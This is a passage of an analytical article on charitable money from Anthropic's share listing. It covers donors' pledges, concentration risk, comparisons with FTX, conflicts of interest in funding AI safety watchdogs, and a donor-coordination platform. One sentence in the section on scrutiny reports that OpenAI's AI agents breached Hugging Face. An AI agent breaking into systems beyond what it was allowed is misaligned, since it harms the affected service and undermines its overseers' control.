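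Employees may matter more to those groups. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 staff take part in a scheme in which the company gives three shares for every one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every one that newer staff pledge. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. The estimate is rough, but the match does cost other shareholders. Weinberg found in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had recorded a non-cash expense for the match in the figures it showed to investors.

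### Pledged, transferred and spent

Headlines about the listing often added these sums together, although they are at very different distances from a charity's bank account.

| Source | Pledged | Transferred | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80 per cent of their equity, $112 billion at the offer price | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5 per cent of the company, possibly rising | 846.8 million shares, to an entity Anthropic owns | No timetable yet |
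| Anthropic's employees | About $23 billion, by TechCrunch's estimate, plus the match | Some shares in donor-advised funds; total unclear | Most must wait until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's gift to San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits | $50 million through 2027 | To a fund at the San Francisco Foundation | First $500,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, for GiveWell's recommendations | $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 | Paid grant by grant | $373.4 million by 30 November 2026 |

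Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company, so the shares transferred to it have only moved from one part of the company to another. American law requires an ordinary private foundation to pay out about 5 per cent of its assets each year and publish a tax return, but these rules do not apply to a company's subsidiary. Anthropic says it will disclose more in the coming months about how it will govern the fund.

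Employees' shares can stall at a later stage. Many employees use donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction and hold the gift until the donor recommends a charity. The law sets no deadline for that recommendation, so a person could honour a pledge in full in 2027 and the money could still be in the account in 2037.

Even Coefficient Giving, which has a long record, has granted only a little over a third of the $1 billion it set aside for 2026, though it may well make large grants in December. The two kinds of promise also expose charities to different risks when markets fall. Coefficient Giving promised GiveWell a dollar amount, so Good Ventures bears the loss if its investments do badly. The founders promised a share of their equity, so if the price falls, the charities hoping for the money would receive less.

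### Moskovitz and Tuna's own Anthropic shares

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and has attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their whole stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to tell *The New York Times* which nonprofit.

It is therefore unclear whether Good Ventures holds any Anthropic shares. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which draws on the foundation's tax filings, lists assets of $7.94 billion, income of $1.51 billion and expenses of $377 million for 2024. Those totals do not identify individual investments, and they probably predate the transfer, since Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* shows an accounting year that ends in June. Foundations have to itemise their investments in these returns,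 so the one for the year to June 2025 should show whether Good Ventures received the shares. If some other kind of charity received them, its return might reveal much less.

Good Ventures has promised $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. According to its filings, that is more than half of its 2024 assets, and the yearly average is about four times what it spent in 2024. The couple also give through other channels, but they presumably expect much more money to come in. Some of it could come from the Anthropic stake, in which case funding for malaria nets in Nigeria would depend partly on Anthropic's share price.

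### Why many donors holding one stock are not many funders

About 2,600 employees and seven founders could all become funders, but they hold the same shares, so their fortunes are linked. If they gave equal amounts, the effective number of funders would run into the thousands. That measure assumes that donors' fortunes are independent, so it overstates how much the new money would reduce the movement's dependence on one or two donors.

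Suppose a fund has $10 billion, 70 per cent of it in one stock. If the stock falls 60 per cent and the fund's other assets hold their value, the fund has $5.8 billion left. If it spends 5 per cent of its assets a year, its grants would have to fall from $500 million to $290 million. If it had already promised $450 million a year for several years, it would be spending nearly 8 per cent of what remained.

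If the same $10 billion were split among a thousand donors, each with 70 per cent in that stock, the total would still fall to $5.8 billion. Every charity they support would lose income in the same month and would be looking for replacement money from donors who had just suffered the same loss.

Suppose N donors have equal fortunes, each equally volatile, and r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (moving in step). Their combined money is as volatile as that of N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r) unrelated donors. A thousand donors are therefore equivalent to about two unrelated donors when r is 0.5, and to 1.25 when r is 0.8. Since adding donors hardly reduces the volatility when their fortunes move together, the donors have to sell the shares and buy something else. A fund would need to hold less than about 17 per cent of its money in a stock to avoid losing more than a tenth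 of its value if that stock fell 60 per cent.

Most of Anthropic's donors can't sell their shares yet, and early trading shows how much money is at risk. Each $1 change in the share price changes the Public Benefit Fund's value by about $847 million. The fund lost about $8 billion between the close on 19 November and the close on 23 November, some fifty times what the FTX Future Fund ever committed. The risk comes from the company as well as the stock market. On 23 November, Anthropic's shares fell while the Nasdaq index rose about 6 per cent.

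Moskovitz's older fortune, which funds Good Ventures, offers some protection because it no longer depends so heavily on Meta's shares. But his fortune and the new donors' might still fall together, because both came from technology companies, and investors' hopes for AI support much of that industry's value.

Having many donors does help with a different problem, which is that under the old arrangement, one grantmaker's opinion of an AI safety project could decide whether it survived. Two thousand new donors will disagree about which causes and charities are best, so a group that one of them rejects can ask another. This could give critics and unusual projects more places to apply, as long as the donors don't all follow the same few advisers.

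### Comparing the new money with FTX's

Dina (2026) suggested in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that AI shares could produce the largest concentration of wealth aligned with the movement since FTX. The similarity worries people who remember FTX's collapse in 2022, but the two cases are more alike in some ways than in others.

| | FTX in 2022 | Anthropic in 2026 |
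|---|---|---|
| Source of the wealth | An exchange that secretly passed customers' deposits to its owner's trading firm, and tokens it had issued | Shares in a company with $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter |
| Audit and disclosure | Private, with no working board or chief financial officer | Detailed public filings and continuing duties to report |
| Ease of selling | Owners could not sell in bulk without crashing the price | A public market, after restrictions of up to 180 days for most holders and 365 for founders |
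| Decision-makers | One man's money | Seven founders, about 2,600 staff and Anthropic's board |
| Clawback risk | High, as grantees learned | Low while Anthropic can pay its debts |
| Reputational ties | MacAskill steered him into finance, advised his fund and vouched for him | Karnofsky works there and is the husband of its president |

The greatest difference between Anthropic and FTX is disclosure. FTX had passed an audit, so a clean audit is weaker evidence than people tend to think. A registration statement is stronger evidence, because American law lets investors sue the company, its directors and the banks selling the shares if it contains a serious falsehood. It also lets critics examine the company in a way they could not examine FTX. Within two days of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) published *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long commentary accusing the company of playing down both the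 danger of AI and what it would sacrifice for safety.

Anthropic's shares could still lose most of their value, as those of honest companies sometimes do. The company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion to $900 billion over many years, mostly on computing, and is relying on very fast growth to pay for it. If a donor honestly loses 60 per cent of a fortune, the charities that depend on that donor are in a better legal position than FTX's grantees were, but they face the same budget shortfall.

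A public market makes the shares easier to sell, but the owners would probably still have to sell gradually over years. At the offer price, the founders' pledge amounts to about 1.35 billion shares. The pledge and the Public Benefit Fund's holding together come to more than twice as many shares as the company sold in its record offering. Charities would bear the risk of the price falling before the shares are sold.

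The number of decision-makers depends on whose money it is. Employees decide where their own money goes, while the Public Benefit Fund belongs to Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The seven founders therefore have a great deal of influence over the fund as well as over their own fortunes, which is better than one person having that influence but still far fewer than two thousand.

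Donations could be clawed back only if the founder or company that made them were insolvent. A founder who sells shares and donates the proceeds is giving personal money, so Anthropic's creditors would usually have no claim on it even if the company later failed. Gifts from the Public Benefit Fund would be more exposed because they would come from the company's own property. If Anthropic were insolvent when it made them, its creditors might try to recover them, as FTX's creditors did. Insolvency looks remote for a company that expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales.

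A more likely way to repeat 2022 is for charities to spend money that donors have only promised, as some EV projects did. A revocable pledge is less secure than a signed grant. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He was cautiously hopeful and saw an important role for medium-sized donors.

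The movement's reputation is less formally tied to Anthropic than it was to FTX in 2022, since MacAskill has no post at Anthropic and its founders say they are not effective altruists, but the personal ties are closer. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, traces them to 2008, when Dario Amodei became involved with GiveWell. He later became friends with Karnofsky. If Anthropic caused a serious accident, the public would probably blame the movement even if no grants had gone through. In the autumn of 2026, the White House was already blaming the movement for Anthropic's warnings about AI.

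### Whether AI money can pay for scrutiny of AI companies

Redwood Research's funding illustrates why critics see a conflict of interest. When OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, OpenAI asked Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. Redwood depends on money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", comparing it to a financial contract whose value follows the price of something else.

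This dependence could do harm even if every researcher is honest. If AI shares crash, safety groups would lose income just as AI companies were looking for costs to cut. The money could also make researchers gentler on AI companies. A group that publishes a damning report on Anthropic may lower the value of its donors' shares, and its staff may meet those donors at the next conference. According to Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, this pressure can matter even if donors never complain.

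Donors have taken some steps to weaken the link. Moskovitz and Tuna gave away their Anthropic stake. Moskovitz has since publicly criticised the company, saying that the couple invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Coefficient Giving also invests in some AI and biosecurity companies because it believes important safety work happens there. It now donates any shares it receives this way to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies Coefficient Giving funds, which is meant to keep its AI policy work credibly independent.

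These measures deal well with personal profit but only partly with other conflicts of interest. The unnamed nonprofit that received the couple's stake still gains when Anthropic's value rises. If it supports the same causes as the couple, a grantmaker who cares about those causes has a reason to hope the shares rise. Naming the nonprofit would let outsiders judge whether this conflict exists. The malaria arrangement is better on this point because the recipient is public and has no part in AI policy. But it covers only companies that Coefficient Giving invests in, and it doesn't address gifts from Anthropic's staff.

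Another reply is that many people in AI safety have attacked Anthropic regardless of the money. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards for AI companies. He said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than a hundred protesters gathered outside its offices to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety in September. Anthropic responded that it remains true to its vision of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe.

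The break with Anthropic is good evidence that people in the field are still willing to criticize the company. It is weaker evidence about the future, because employees had not yet turned most of their shares into cash when the critics spoke. Protesters and people who have resigned also have less to lose than a laboratory with forty salaries to pay. A better test would compare what groups publish about Anthropic before and after they start receiving money from its staff, using groups that never take it as a control. Funders could make that possible by requiring grantees to disclose such gifts.

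Anthropic's direct payments raise the same question more sharply. It has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Both may sincerely want those safeguards, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in which rules legislatures adopt, and people will find it hard to see a campaign it finances as an outside check on it.

A safety group that refused all AI wealth would have few other sources of funding. Governments fund some research but have their own reasons to favour national companies. Small donors rarely pay for technical work whose results they cannot judge. A watchdog funded by AI fortunes is probably better than none, provided it has several such donors, keeps cash in reserve and does not get most of its budget from one company's staff.

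### Critics and defenders of the new wealth

Shultz objects to the donors themselves. He argues that effective altruism encourages a certain kind of technology executive to believe that they understand the world better than everyone else and so should decide where their money goes. He thinks rich people have always done this, and that effective altruism gives them a better excuse. He also dislikes putting numbers on human lives. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, Amodei compared giving $10,000 to a tuberculosis group with giving it to one that vaccinates children, and wrote that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. A former White House official has used the same passage to attack Anthropic.

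Defenders can answer that anyone choosing between those two charities ranks the deaths they prevent, even if they never write the ranking down. Amodei stated his ranking, other people could argue with it, and he later changed his mind. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does not answer Shultz's complaint about power, because the people affected by a billionaire's decision have no vote on it, however transparent the calculation.

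In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) doubts that the donors will keep their promises. She argues that a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by their total consequences) can easily conclude that a self-serving act is for the general good, for example because a mansion may help to recruit richer donors. She also retells a former employee's account of being asked in his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, without knowing whether the offer depended on his answer. A promise made under those conditions is weaker evidence of generosity than it looks.

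Her view has some historical support. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thought AI donors might act faster than earlier ones, because they believe they are living through a time of great danger and promise. Adam Nash, whose company provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff, also expected them to give quickly, although his business benefits if people believe they will.

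Peter Singer takes the most hopeful view, calling the new wealth "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. The size of the founders' pledge supports his view, since a tenth of it would provide about $11 billion for global health, probably more than Coefficient Giving has given to all its causes combined. Someone who dislikes the donors' philosophy might still prefer that to the founders keeping the money.

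Stock and Singer disagree partly about what the donors will do, and some of this will become clear after the founders' sale restrictions end, by November 2027. If the founders report their giving, anyone can then compare how many shares they have given away with the 80 per cent they promised.

### Sharing out the decisions

More donors will make coordination harder, since each must find good projects and work out who else is paying for them. An early investor in a business gets the best terms, but a donor can benefit from going last, because if somebody else funds a project first, the donor can spend the money on something only they care about. So each donor waits, and the project may run out of cash.

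Lightcone Infrastructure, which had its own long dispute with the FTX estate, has built a platform to deal with this. Lightcone Commons lets donors see applications and nearly all the assessments of them before committing any money, and leave at any time. Each funder ranks the projects they want to support. When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

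Suppose three people are giving $6 million, $3 million and $1 million (invented numbers), and all want to fund a $500,000 project. They split the cost in proportion to their giving, paying $300,000, $150,000 and $50,000. If the largest donor does not want the project, the other two pay $375,000 and $125,000. The rule is easy to understand, and it stops a small donor from having to match a large one. Donors still have some reason to cheat, because hiding their interest in a popular project shifts its cost to others. Lightcone concedes that the rule is imperfect but considers it good enough.

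Donors who lack the time to read applications can follow one or more evaluators, whom the platform recruits or the donors bring with them. Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money given on their advice, and Lightcone takes another 3 per cent. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz, who was one of the evaluators, expected the first round to be $20 million, which would mean $1 million in fees. Any donor giving away at least $100,000 in the year could join. The method comes from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has used it for years with one large donor's money.

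Unlike the Future Fund's regranters, the funders on Lightcone Commons bring their own money, so the round can continue if one leaves. But if most of them work at Anthropic, a crash in its shares would still hurt them all at once. Paying evaluators according to the donations they attract may also favour well-known evaluators, and if fifty donors copy the same evaluator, that evaluator is in effect deciding for all of them.

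Coefficient Giving has also handed over some decisions. It used to pay for each grant that GiveWell recommended, but it will give the new malaria money to GiveWell and let it choose the grants. GiveWell will make some of them through a joint programme with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria work. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell for 2026 alone is about fifty times the size of Lightcone Commons' first round.
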